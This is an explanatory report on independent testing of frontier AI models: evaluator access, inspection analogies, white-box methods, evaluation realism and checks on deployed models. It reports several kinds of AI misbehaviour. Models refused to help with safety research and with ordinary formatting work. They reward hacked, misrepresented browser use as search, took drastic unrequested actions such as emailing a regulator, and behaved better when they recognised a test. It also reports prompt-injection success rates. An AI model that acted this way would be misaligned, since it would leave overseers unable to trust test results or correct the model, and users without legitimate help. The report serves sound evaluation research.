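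Adan and colleagues point out that AEF-1 assumes the evaluator already has access. They ask whether evaluators can get adequate access on their own terms and keep it. In their study of African projects, they rated independence as "partial" when a team controlled the design and publication of its work but relied on resources that someone else could withdraw. By that measure, any evaluator who depends on a developer for early access is at best partly independent.

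AEF-1 also leaves open who is qualified to evaluate a model. The EU's AI Office was still asking experts about qualifications and independence in mid-2026, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026).

### Relying on developers' goodwill

Cooperation gives evaluators information they would struggle to get otherwise. METR said it had more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, for the May report than in earlier work with developers. It also thinks evaluators can try methods more easily before a formal oversight system adds its own procedures. This is a good argument while the methods are still immature, since a law written too early could entrench poor ones.

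Evaluators can protect their independence to some extent. METR relies on donations, has a policy on conflicts of interest, and promises to disclose any conflict it cannot remove. But evaluators still need access to unreleased models, which only the developers can give.

METR has been unusually frank about how this dependence affected its May report. It wanted to stay on good terms with the companies, so it set a fairly high bar for challenging removals and avoided inviting comparisons between them. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and a careful evaluator with no ties to the companies might have dropped the weak claims anyway. The missing comparisons are a greater loss, because regulators and customers may well want to know which company manages its risks worst.

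Funding is another difficulty. In September 2026 the heads of six large technology companies signed a White House document that included a pledge to work with independent evaluators, NPR reported. Nobody had settled who would pay those evaluators, how much access they would get or whom they would report to, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. A proposal that Tech Policy Press published in July 2025 would have developers pay into a common fund, so that no evaluator depended on one company's fees. The Frontier Model Forum would bring together the first contributors. The Forum is the developers' own body, though, so the fund would need rules to stop its members from collectively favouring lenient evaluators.

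Evaluators also depend on employees who know where to look. OpenAI dismissed three people in autumn 2026 for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. The public evidence does not settle why they were dismissed, but Balesni said former colleagues had become afraid to talk to third parties. If so, evaluators may learn less even where their formal access improves.

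### Anthropic and Mythos 5.1

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI before releasing it on 1 September 2026, which is the clearest example of how easily an evaluator can lose access. In August the institute had publicised the unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents. Anthropic had not explained its decision, and nothing published connects it with that disclosure. But an evaluator with no right of access has to consider that a developer it criticises might withhold the next model.

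Critics disagreed about what had gone wrong. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the exclusion a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI. If he is right, American testers could not fully make up for AISI's absence. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, blamed the reliance on voluntary testing and wanted governments to make independent testing mandatory.

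Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, expected more exclusions. He argued that the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset and could see a British-led network of institutes as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. The American lawyer Preston Byrne blamed Britain, suggesting that it would get software earlier if it regulated online speech less.

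The British government played the matter down. A spokesperson said that AISI continued to work closely with industry, including Anthropic, and that the week before it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of release. TNW noted that withholding one model might be a single decision rather than a policy, and suggested watching the next launch. Meanwhile, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the older Mythos 5 after months of talks, but did not have Mythos 5.1.

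Help Net Security reported that AISI was among the outside organisations that tested Anthropic's 5.2 models before their release in November, so the exclusion has not so far become a standing policy. Newton-Rex's objection still applies, because testing remains voluntary and Anthropic could withhold a later model from testing.

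## How far a model can be inspected, compared with a physical object

Even with access to a model before its release, evaluators cannot inspect it the way a mechanic inspects an aircraft. Aviation and nuclear inspectors also work quickly on other people's property, but the faults they look for usually leave physical traces.

### An aircraft between flights

In a ramp inspection, an official checks an aircraft on the ground between two flights. European countries run these checks under common rules from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). They inspect aircraft from airlines outside the EU and from airlines that another member state oversees.

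According to the aviation reference page *Ramp Inspections*, an aircraft inspector has a checklist of 54 items, including the pilots' licences, the manuals in the cockpit, the safety equipment, the cargo and the aircraft's technical condition. If the aircraft's stop is too short for the whole list, the inspector leaves items out, because the policy is to delay an aircraft only for safety reasons.

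Aircraft inspectors also save time by using a catalogue of known faults. EASA's *Inspection Instructions and Pre-Described Findings* (2022) runs to 304 pages and helps them decide how serious each fault is. According to EASA's *2025 Ramp Inspection data* (2026), inspectors reported 9,803 faults in the two more serious of three categories in 2025. They used a ready-made description for 87% of these, so aircraft mostly go wrong in familiar ways. Evaluators of AI models have no catalogue as complete, and the ability that worries them most may be one that no earlier model had.

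### A nuclear site

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites, sometimes at short notice, to check that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Inspectors compare a site's records with what the state has reported, then verify that the material is there. The IAEA likens this part of the work to a bank audit.

*A day in the life of a safeguards inspector* (Henriques, 2016) follows an inspector through a reactor site. The inspector checks the seals on the reactor, the stores of fresh and spent fuel, and the surveillance cameras, often with an escort from the operator. Inspectors may ask staff to move a spent fuel assembly for further examination, according to the IAEA's *A day in the life of a nuclear safeguards inspector*. They may also wipe surfaces with cotton and send the dust to laboratories. These swipes can reveal the enrichment level of a particle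 smaller than a speck of dust, but the analysis takes days or weeks (Georgia Tech), so the results arrive after the inspectors have left.

Inspectors leave seals on equipment and material between visits, and a broken seal shows that somebody may have used what was behind it. In one year, the IAEA counted 25,600 installed seals and 2,975 verifications in the field.

Nuclear inspectors depend on cooperation too. A state can reject a proposed inspector and have those it accepts accompanied, according to teaching slides by Nuclear Policy 101 (2025). But Switzerland's *Safeguards Ordinance of 4 June 2021* allows inspectors on site to attach seals, install measuring instruments, take photographs and samples, and examine operating records. An ordinary pre-release test of a model has no equivalent to an instrument that keeps measuring after the evaluator leaves.

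### What the weights don't reveal

An inspector who sees a badly worn tyre knows roughly what will happen if nobody replaces it. Someone could read every one of a model's weights and still not know whether the model would help with a cyberattack. The model's behaviour depends on how billions of weights combine when it receives a particular input, and nobody can yet predict that behaviour reliably by reading them. Evaluators therefore have to run the model and watch what it does.

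Physical objects can also have faults that are invisible from the outside, such as a crack inside an aircraft's turbine blade. But engineers know where such cracks form and how they grow, so they can choose a scan that will probably find one. Researchers have found internal patterns in models that accompany ideas such as lying and honesty. These patterns are useful clues, but no scan of a model can yet rule out a dangerous ability.

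### Which version is answering

An evaluator who tests a model over the internet sends text to the developer's server and gets text back. The evaluator often has only the developer's word for which model wrote the reply.

In 2026, when users of Claude Fable 5 asked about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or AI engineering in Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Opus 4.8, answered some of the questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done each task.

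Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* describes a case that would be harder to detect. Fable's system card disclosed that the system would silently give worse answers if a filter caught someone using the model to develop leading AI models. A tester who triggered that filter could have measured a weakened model without knowing it.

In November 2026 Anthropic released a prototype called FlashProve. With it, a developer publishes a mathematical fingerprint of a model's weights and can then prove that a model with that fingerprint generated a particular reply. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. An evaluator could use this somewhat like a seal, to confirm that customers are getting the model it tested. In tests on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion weights, checking a proof took about 17 seconds, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources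 FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

Producing a FlashProve proof takes roughly 70 to 95 times the computing time of ordinary processing, according to Ticong in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*. That makes it impractical to prove every reply, but a developer might be able to prove a small random sample. Anthropic has not announced plans to add FlashProve to its commercial services. The proof covers only the weights, so a new filter around the same weights could still change what customers receive.

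The research organisation FAR.AI reported in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) that proving which version of a model is running looked feasible with current methods. Developers also have a reason to want this proof, because it would help them notice if an insider had tampered with a model. Special hardware that protects a running program could provide similar assurance at a much lower cost, but the evaluator would have to trust the hardware.

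### Where a model is easier to inspect

A developer can make exact copies of a model, so a result for one copy applies to every other copy with the same settings, tools and safeguards, whereas each aircraft wears in its own way and a good result for one reveals little about the next. Evaluators can learn about an AI product with millions of users by testing one version, but a fault in that version reaches all of those users.

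Evaluators can also run thousands of tests at once, and they can run destructive tests on a copy of the model without harming the original. For example, they can train a copy to be as dangerous as possible and then delete it. An aviation inspector who breaks a wing to find out how much stress it can take can't then clear that aircraft to fly.

A third advantage is that testers can return to an earlier point in a conversation. Petri, an open-source testing tool from Anthropic, uses one AI model to question another. If the model under test refuses a request or treats it as a possible trap, the questioner can go back several steps and try a different approach. The tested model has no memory of the first attempt.

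Exact repetition is difficult, however. Models usually choose their words partly at random, and small differences in how computers round numbers can change the text. Ticong reports that in FlashProve's tests, none of 192 replies from ordinary computing matched the choices of a version that used whole-number arithmetic at every position. Evaluators who want repeatable results need the right weights and control over both the randomness and the arithmetic.

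Testing a copy of a model can't damage the original, but the copy can still do harm elsewhere. Tests in 2026 showed this when agents reached real organisations.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues divide outside evaluators' access into three levels, AL1 to AL3. Each combines access to the model, information about it and time.

| | AL1: black-box | AL2: grey-box | AL3: white-box |
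|---|---|---|---|
| **Access to the model** | Questions and answers, several checkpoints, a helpful-only version, the raw chain of thought, filters on or off | Adds fine-tuning, control of how the model picks words, the probability of each word, and the filters' responses | Adds all internal values, training with custom goals, and direct access to the filters |
| **Information** | Standing instructions, tools, safeguards, excluded training topics, brief statements about internal tests | Adds technical settings and a detailed account of the developer's test methods | Adds a breakdown of training data, full internal test reports and records, and filter thresholds |
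| **Time** | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| **What evaluators can find** | Obvious weaknesses | Abilities that appear after fine-tuning, and gaps in particular safeguards | Abilities and behaviour that questions alone miss, and errors in the developer's own tests |
| **Suitable for** | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in ability | Very large jumps, or releases that depend on the result |

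By this measure, most known evaluation windows were too short even for AL1. Evaluators can still have more than AL1 in other respects, since a developer may offer deep access for a week or shallow access for a month. Charnock and colleagues accept such mixtures but don't think one kind of access can fully replace another. For example, some hidden triggers are very hard to find by questioning the model, even with full information about the training data.

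They consider AL2 feasible for developers, partly because OpenAI had already let some outsiders fine-tune models and see word probabilities. White-box methods had worked well on open models, but as of January 2026 no outside evaluator had tried them on a closed one. The evidence for AL3 therefore came from models that anyone can download, which may be less capable and less well protected than those a developer keeps private.

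The information column matters as much as the first. A developer might report a low score on a weapons test without mentioning that the safeguards were on and the model had refused most of the questions. An evaluator can catch this from the full records, but not from a yes-or-no statement about whether the outside results agree with the company's own.

### Apollo's case for white-box access

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) bases its case for deeper access on evaluation awareness, especially when a model recognises a test without mentioning it.

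Anthropic used probes, which are simple detectors trained on a model's internal values, to look for signs that Claude Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. It found such signs in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned its suspicion in only 0.8%. In other work, Anthropic used a method that turns internal values into readable text and found signs of awareness 16% of the time, although the model never expressed it. These figures are estimates because detectors make mistakes, but someone who read only the model's words would have missed most of the apparent cases.

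Apollo Research and OpenAI also edited the written reasoning of o3, an OpenAI model, to test whether awareness of being evaluated changes its behaviour. When they removed passages in which o3 considered that it might be in a test, the share of runs with covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the share fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Both changes are what one would expect if the belief itself affected behaviour. The experiment requires changing the model's reasoning partway through, which ordinary customer access does not allow.

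Developers can also alter a model's internal values while it runs, which is called "steering". When Anthropic suppressed internal patterns linked to being tested in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have the same controls whenever a developer uses them. More generally, it proposes parity, under which outsiders get whatever access the developer's own testers had unless the developer can show that outsiders don't need it.

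Apollo Research has an interest in this argument, since it carries out tests of this kind. Steering is also imprecise and may disturb other parts of the model's processing, so some of the extra misbehaviour could be a side effect. But the o3 experiment supported the same conclusion using a different method, and much of the other evidence comes from a developer with little reason to exaggerate the problem. The argument for parity seems strong, since parity would require only tools that already exist and would let outsiders check results that only the developer can produce at present.

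### What developers fear, and the proposed answers

A developer's weights may be its most valuable property. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluator who can see a model's word probabilities might work out its size and some of its design. With full internal access, a dishonest evaluator might recover part of the weights. Helpful-only versions could assist a real attack, and leaked notes on how to defeat a filter would be useful to criminals. Evaluators who work for several companies might also carry ideas between them without meaning to.

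The usual answer is to keep the weights on the developer's servers. The evaluator sends an instruction through a secure interface, for example to record certain internal values during a conversation, and gets back only the result. For the most sensitive work, evaluators can go to the developer's offices and use its computers under supervision, much as nuclear inspectors accept an escort. Contracts and limits on each evaluator's access add protection. Apollo Research also suggests isolated test environments but leaves the technical details to future research.

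Secrecy can also protect the evaluator. Google DeepMind (August 2026) described "double-blind" evaluations, in which the model's owner and the evaluator work through a protected section of a computer chip. This is meant to keep test questions confidential, so that the developer can't train a model on them and inflate its score.

These methods address concerns about theft better than concerns about extra work. Charnock and colleagues note that privacy tools still need to become more efficient for large computations, and that some require everyone involved to be online at the same time. Engineers would have to build and test such an interface before the evaluation begins. If they start on the day a one-week window opens, the evaluator may get nothing useful from it.

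### How much white-box methods add in a short test

Some deeper access saves time immediately. Suppose a model chooses the dangerous answer to a multiple-choice question 1% of the time. An evaluator who can see only the answers might ask 1,000 times and learn that the rate is between about 0.5% and 1.8%. One who can see the probability the model assigns to each answer can read the rate directly after asking once. This works less well when the model writes a long chain of thought first, because each chain can lead to a different probability.

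Fine-tuning takes longer but can still fit into a week or two if the evaluator already has the training data. Internal probes take more work because someone has to collect contrasting examples, train the probe and check that it detects the intended concept, such as deception, rather than an unusual topic. A probe made for one model often needs at least some further work before it can be used on another.

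Charnock and colleagues conclude that evaluators generally need more time to benefit from deeper access, and that extra documents are less useful when nobody has time to read them. In a short test, evaluators with white-box access will probably gain most by using probes and steering controls that the developer has already built. Because they would be relying on the developer's tools, they should first check them on a few cases with known answers.

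### METR's deep access at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic's research pace, published in November 2026, shows what evaluators can learn from extensive information, though the public may see little of it. METR studied the company more than the inside of any model. According to thezvi, its staff saw data on computing power, the efficiency of training methods, the amount of code written, spending on AI agents and employees' estimates of how much AI helped them. Two Anthropic researchers met METR frequently and spent substantial time gathering data. In a few cases, the company withheld information it considered too sensitive.

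The access mattered, and so did the 11 weeks. METR wanted to know whether anything, such as a shortage of data or computing power, would soon slow Anthropic down. METR's understanding changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it was still not confident at the end. An evaluator with only two weeks might have published one of the earlier views.

METR could also compare two versions of the risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. The public version said AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The two versions don't strictly contradict each other, but few readers of the public one would have guessed 1.97. METR concluded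 that the public report understated the acceleration overall (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*), which no testing of the released models could have revealed.

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the key evidence. METR could disclose that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. METR shared its main conclusions freely and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but it found some removals hard to describe without revealing secrets.

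The remaining evidence included Anthropic's combined benchmark scores, which had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish called the removed details commercially sensitive and said that helping competitors go faster would worsen the danger METR was studying.

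The argument that publishing details would help competitors has some merit, but it could justify withholding almost any detailed evidence about how AI speeds up research. The company under study also decided what was too dangerous to publish. Outside readers can't check the withheld evidence the way a second aviation inspector can check a report of a worn tyre by looking at the tyre. A second independent group could read the full report in confidence and state publicly whether it agreed, without giving competitors the details.

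### Objects that notice the inspector

An aircraft tyre has the same amount of tread whether or not anyone is inspecting it, even if the airline tidies up beforehand. Machines that contain software can behave differently when tested. Volkswagen's engineers, for example, programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. An AI model can behave differently under test without anyone deliberately programming it to, because it can learn during training what tests look like.

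The simplest way to measure this awareness is to count how often a model mentions, without prompting, that it may be in a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this about 13% of the time in Anthropic's tests in 2025, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. The count is a minimum, since a model may notice and not mention it. Evaluators can also show the model a test and a real conversation and ask which is which. That result is closer to a maximum, because a model that can tell them apart when asked may not otherwise consider the question. Evaluators with access to the model's internals can get further evidence from probes and steering.

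A model may recognise a test without trying to fool anyone. Anthropic suspected that noticing a test reminded Sonnet 4.5 of its ethical principles. When researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested, the model misbehaved more in some cases but remained at least as well behaved as earlier Claude models. This explanation is only partly reassuring to someone relying on the test, because the model may still behave worse when nothing reminds it of those principles.

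### The UK institute's case study

Britain's AISI tested whether Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 would sabotage safety research (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company and had to study or change another model. The testers varied the purpose of the research, the method, whether the model worked alone, and whether the work might lead to its own replacement.

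They found no confirmed sabotage. An automated grader flagged a small number of runs, but human reviewers read a sample of these and judged each one a false alarm. In most of them, the model made a poor choice for a reasonable purpose.

Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help, however. They objected to some research aims, such as making models less inclined to preserve themselves, and to taking part in their own training. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 refused much less. Refusals also occurred in ordinary work, where Sonnet 4.5 once declined to help an AISI researcher format text describing the test scenarios. An open refusal is much less dangerous than secret sabotage, but it gives testers less evidence about sabotage, because a model that won't start a task can't sabotage it.

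Across all the scenarios, the early Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it. The figures for Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the testers couldn't see its reasoning, so its result is not comparable with the others.

Souly and colleagues tried to make the tests more convincing by copying the tools and instructions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In this imitation, they ran summaries of real tasks that AISI staff had given Claude Code. The Claude models could hardly distinguish the results from the real records. The best one was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

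The sabotage tests were still easy to recognise. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* attributes the difference to the task. The imitation had made the surroundings mostly realistic, but a request to change another model's values looks suspicious in any setting. Souly and colleagues point out that this matters less if the model would be given the same task in real use, where it would look equally suspicious. That argument works for an AI company's internal assistant but is weaker for tests of extreme situations that a model will rarely or never face.

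### Making tests more realistic

Researchers from AISI, Anthropic and other organisations have since tried two further improvements (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*). The testing model drafted several versions of each message, and a copy of the model under test criticised the drafts and picked the one that looked most like real use. For coding tests, the researchers also placed the model under test inside a real coding agent, with its usual instructions and tools.

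To measure realism, they asked each model whether a test or a real conversation was more realistic. The percentages below show how often it chose the test. A model that couldn't tell the difference would choose the test half the time.

| Model | Standard test | With improved messages | Standard coding test | Inside a real coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
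| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Both methods helped, and on coding tests they worked better together than alone. But Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could still spot nearly every test when asked. AISI's earlier figure of 62% looks much better mainly because it came from ordinary tasks, while these tests tried to provoke misbehaviour. These tests also used newer models.

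Unrealistic tests can exaggerate one problem and hide another. In the standard tests, GPT-5.5 sometimes took drastic steps that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator about wrongdoing. In the realistic versions, it raised the matter inside the organisation instead. Sonnet 4.6 tended to refuse when a standard test made the harm obvious, but went along more often in realistic versions, where the harm was part of routine work.

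The improved messages required a lot of computing. With a similar amount, Ahlqvist and colleagues could let the testing model take 235 turns instead of 30, and the longer tests found more worrying behaviour. They recommend longer tests for finding as many faults as possible, and realistic ones when evaluators suspect that a model is behaving well only because it recognises the test. A team with a week could run long tests first and save the realistic versions for the results that matter most. The team would have to read some of the records, because the realistic tests tended to drift from the behaviour they were meant to examine.

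### What awareness does to a clean result

According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, while the two behaved similarly on most alignment tests. If the newer model more often recognises that it is being tested, similar scores are weaker evidence that it is about as safe as the older one.

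thezvi also suspects that awareness lowered Astra's results in biology. OpenAI's own basic tests showed a slight decline from the previous model, while an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. The two may simply have tested different skills, and thezvi's explanation remains a guess. But it shows that awareness could undermine capability tests as well, if a model does less than its best when it recognises a dangerous subject.

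A clean result can be much weaker evidence if the model recognised that it was being tested, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model completes 3,000 independent trials without misbehaving, and always behaves well when it recognises a test. If it recognised 10% of the trials, the other 2,700 still count, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises only from 0.1% to about 0.11%. If it recognised 99%, only 30 trials count and the bound is about 10%. Running more trials of the same kind would be inefficient, because the model would recognise nearly all of those too.

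Evaluators rarely know which of these cases applies. Counting how often a model mentions a test may greatly underestimate how often it recognises one, while asking it to tell tests from real conversations may greatly overestimate this. Evaluators can at least report results separately for runs with and without signs of awareness, and steer the model in a sample of runs if the developer allows it. If behaviour hardly changes, the clean result deserves more confidence.

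A bad result is more reliable than a good one, because a model that misbehaves even when it suspects a test has still shown that it can. But a model that believes a computer network is simulated may attack it more freely than it would a real one, so evaluators should find out what the model believed before estimating how often it would do the same in ordinary use.

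## Spot checks on models already in use

Outsiders can check a released model by using it like any other customer, and developers can check it by sampling their users' conversations. Authorities can demand much deeper access, but the main European power to do so requires them to tell the developer first.

### Outsiders who test the public product

An outside tester needs only an ordinary account or paid access to the developer's API, the interface through which other software sends requests to the model. The tester writes scenarios, runs each one several times, saves the replies with the date and the model's name, and scores them. The developer has no right to approve the results before publication, whereas OpenAI had that right over METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

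In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison of leading models. One of its tests measures "reward hacking", in which a model exploits a flaw in a task's scoring instead of doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate of any model, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8%, followed by xAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9%, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

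Gray Swan wants the rate to be very close to zero because agents get many chances a day to cheat in ordinary work. An agent that had 20 chances a day and took 0.8% of them would cheat about once a week. At 62.8%, it would cheat 12 or 13 times a day.

With 25 scenarios, small differences between models mean little. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%. A single scenario could therefore account for nearly all of the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models, but not for the gap between 4% and 63%.

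The true rates may also be higher. AISI uses a language model to look for cheating in its own tests, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the resulting counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. Gray Swan's count could be too low for the same reason. Once developers know a public tracker's scenarios, they can also train their models on similar ones, which may improve the score more than it improves behaviour elsewhere.

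The tracker has 17 measures, and a company's models can do well on one and badly on another. Gray Swan also tested indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. These attacks succeeded least often against two of Google's newer models, Gemini 4 Argon (2.3%) and Gemini 4 Carbon (2.5%). They succeeded most often against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, at 94.3% across 15 attacks, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*.

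Gray Swan says it pays for its public assessments itself and keeps editorial control. It developed 12 of its tests jointly with Nvidia, which could have given it a reason to favor Nvidia's models, but those models did poorly on both cheating and prompt injection.

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models, as OpenAI described that August. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that each company gave the other special API access with relaxed filters. Although the models were public, these tests were not spot checks, because both companies knew about them and neither tested exactly what customers were using. Shortly afterwards, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access in a dispute over terms of use, which both companies described as unrelated to the tests.

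### Has the provider swapped the model?

A tester who examines a model in March cannot assume that the provider will still be serving the same model in June. The provider could replace it with a cheaper one under the same name, or store its weights at lower precision to save memory, and outsiders would see only slight differences in the text.

In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin sent the same prompts to a commercial service and to a reference copy of the model, then used a statistical test to check whether both sets of replies could plausibly have come from the same source. With about 10 replies per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77% across the model alterations they tried. When they tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, replies from 11 did not match those from the weights Meta had released.

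A mismatch is a reason to ask questions, but it does not prove fraud. The provider may have a software bug or have changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation.

The method also needs a trustworthy reference. Testers can download Llama and use it as the reference, but only OpenAI has a copy of GPT-6.2 Astra. For a closed model, testers can save replies on release day and compare later replies with them, which will reveal a change but not what changed. Evaluators who had access before release could do better by saving replies from the version they tested and repeating the prompts on the public product.

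A provider that wanted to hide a swap could send only some requests to the cheaper model. If it diverted 10% of them at random, the average difference would shrink to a tenth of its size, and testers would need about 100 times as many replies to detect it. Cai, Shi and colleagues found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) that tests based on text alone are poor at detecting this kind of mixing. Word probabilities give stronger evidence, but many providers withhold them. A cryptographic proof such as Anthropic's FlashProve would be stronger still, if providers offered it.

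### Developers who sample live conversations

A model's developer can see how people use it, which outsiders have to guess. The developer draws a random sample of recent conversations, removes names and account details, and has another model label each reply against fixed definitions of misbehaviour. The share of replies labelled as misbehaviour is an estimate of how often users encounter it.

OpenAI has combined this with a way of forecasting how its next model will behave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

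1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Count the known kinds, and use those rates as a forecast.
5. After release, make the same counts on real conversations with the new model, and compare.

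Only the last step checks a model already in use. The first four are a pre-release test that uses real conversations instead of invented ones.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four versions of GPT-5, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing banned sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. The typical forecast of how often a misbehaviour would occur was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If the true rate was 10 in 100,000 replies, such a forecast would be about 7 or 15.

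The forecasts got the direction of change right 84% of the time for behaviours whose rate changed by at least half between models. On the banned-content categories, where OpenAI could compare methods, the forecasts were right 92% of the time, while its usual test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before, was right 54% of the time.

For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which assumed that every rate would stay where it had been with the previous model. Replaying conversations was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours but no better overall. Many of the rates had barely moved, so assuming no change was a good guess. Replay did best on the behaviours that did change, where it was more accurate for 8 of 11, and those are the ones a developer most needs to know about before release.

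The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic and presents this to the user as a search. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the replay software and the software that serves the public. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the live system, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

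Replay also makes tests harder to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of the real ones and 5.1% of the replayed ones as tests. For conventional tests, the figure was at least 98.9%. The model often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

Agents are harder to replay, because an agent may use tools hundreds of times, and each step depends on files and websites that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with the company's coding agent. At first, a model asked to pick the real record from a pair chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once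 the imitator had the original record, a copy of the code from the time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

### Related uses of live data

Developers can also use live conversations to find out whether their tests are realistic. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model Beam mentioned being in a test during safety evaluations and during real use. The rates were similar except on the jailbreak test. Such comparisons are useful for finding contrived scenarios, but only when the model mentions its suspicion.

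The LURE method adds a test question to the end of a record of an agent's real work. According to Ahlqvist and colleagues, this is nearly as realistic as a genuine conversation, although the question may still look out of place. AISI used its own staff's work with Claude Code for a similar purpose, so an outside group without access to customers' data can at least use its own staff's data.

### Privacy and its blind spots

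OpenAI's sample included only conversations from people who let the company use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, business accounts, the API, the coding agent Codex and conversations with attached files. The company automatically removed identifying details and published only totals.

These limits protect users, but they also remove some of the riskiest activity from the data. Someone planning a crime has good reason to opt out of data sharing or use a temporary chat, and anyone building an automated attack would probably use the API. OpenAI's rates are therefore estimates for ordinary ChatGPT users who share their data, and could be much too low for people trying to avoid notice.

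OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. In a service that handles 10 million messages a day, such behaviour could occur up to 50 times a day.

The developer also chooses the sample, runs the count and decides what to publish. To test whether outsiders could do similar work, Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose contributors had agreed to its release. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for OpenAI's recent data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would behave better, they were right 63.9% of the time. This method is not accurate enough to settle a close comparison, but an outside group could use it to notice that a developer's published rate looks far too low.

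### Article 92 of the EU AI Act

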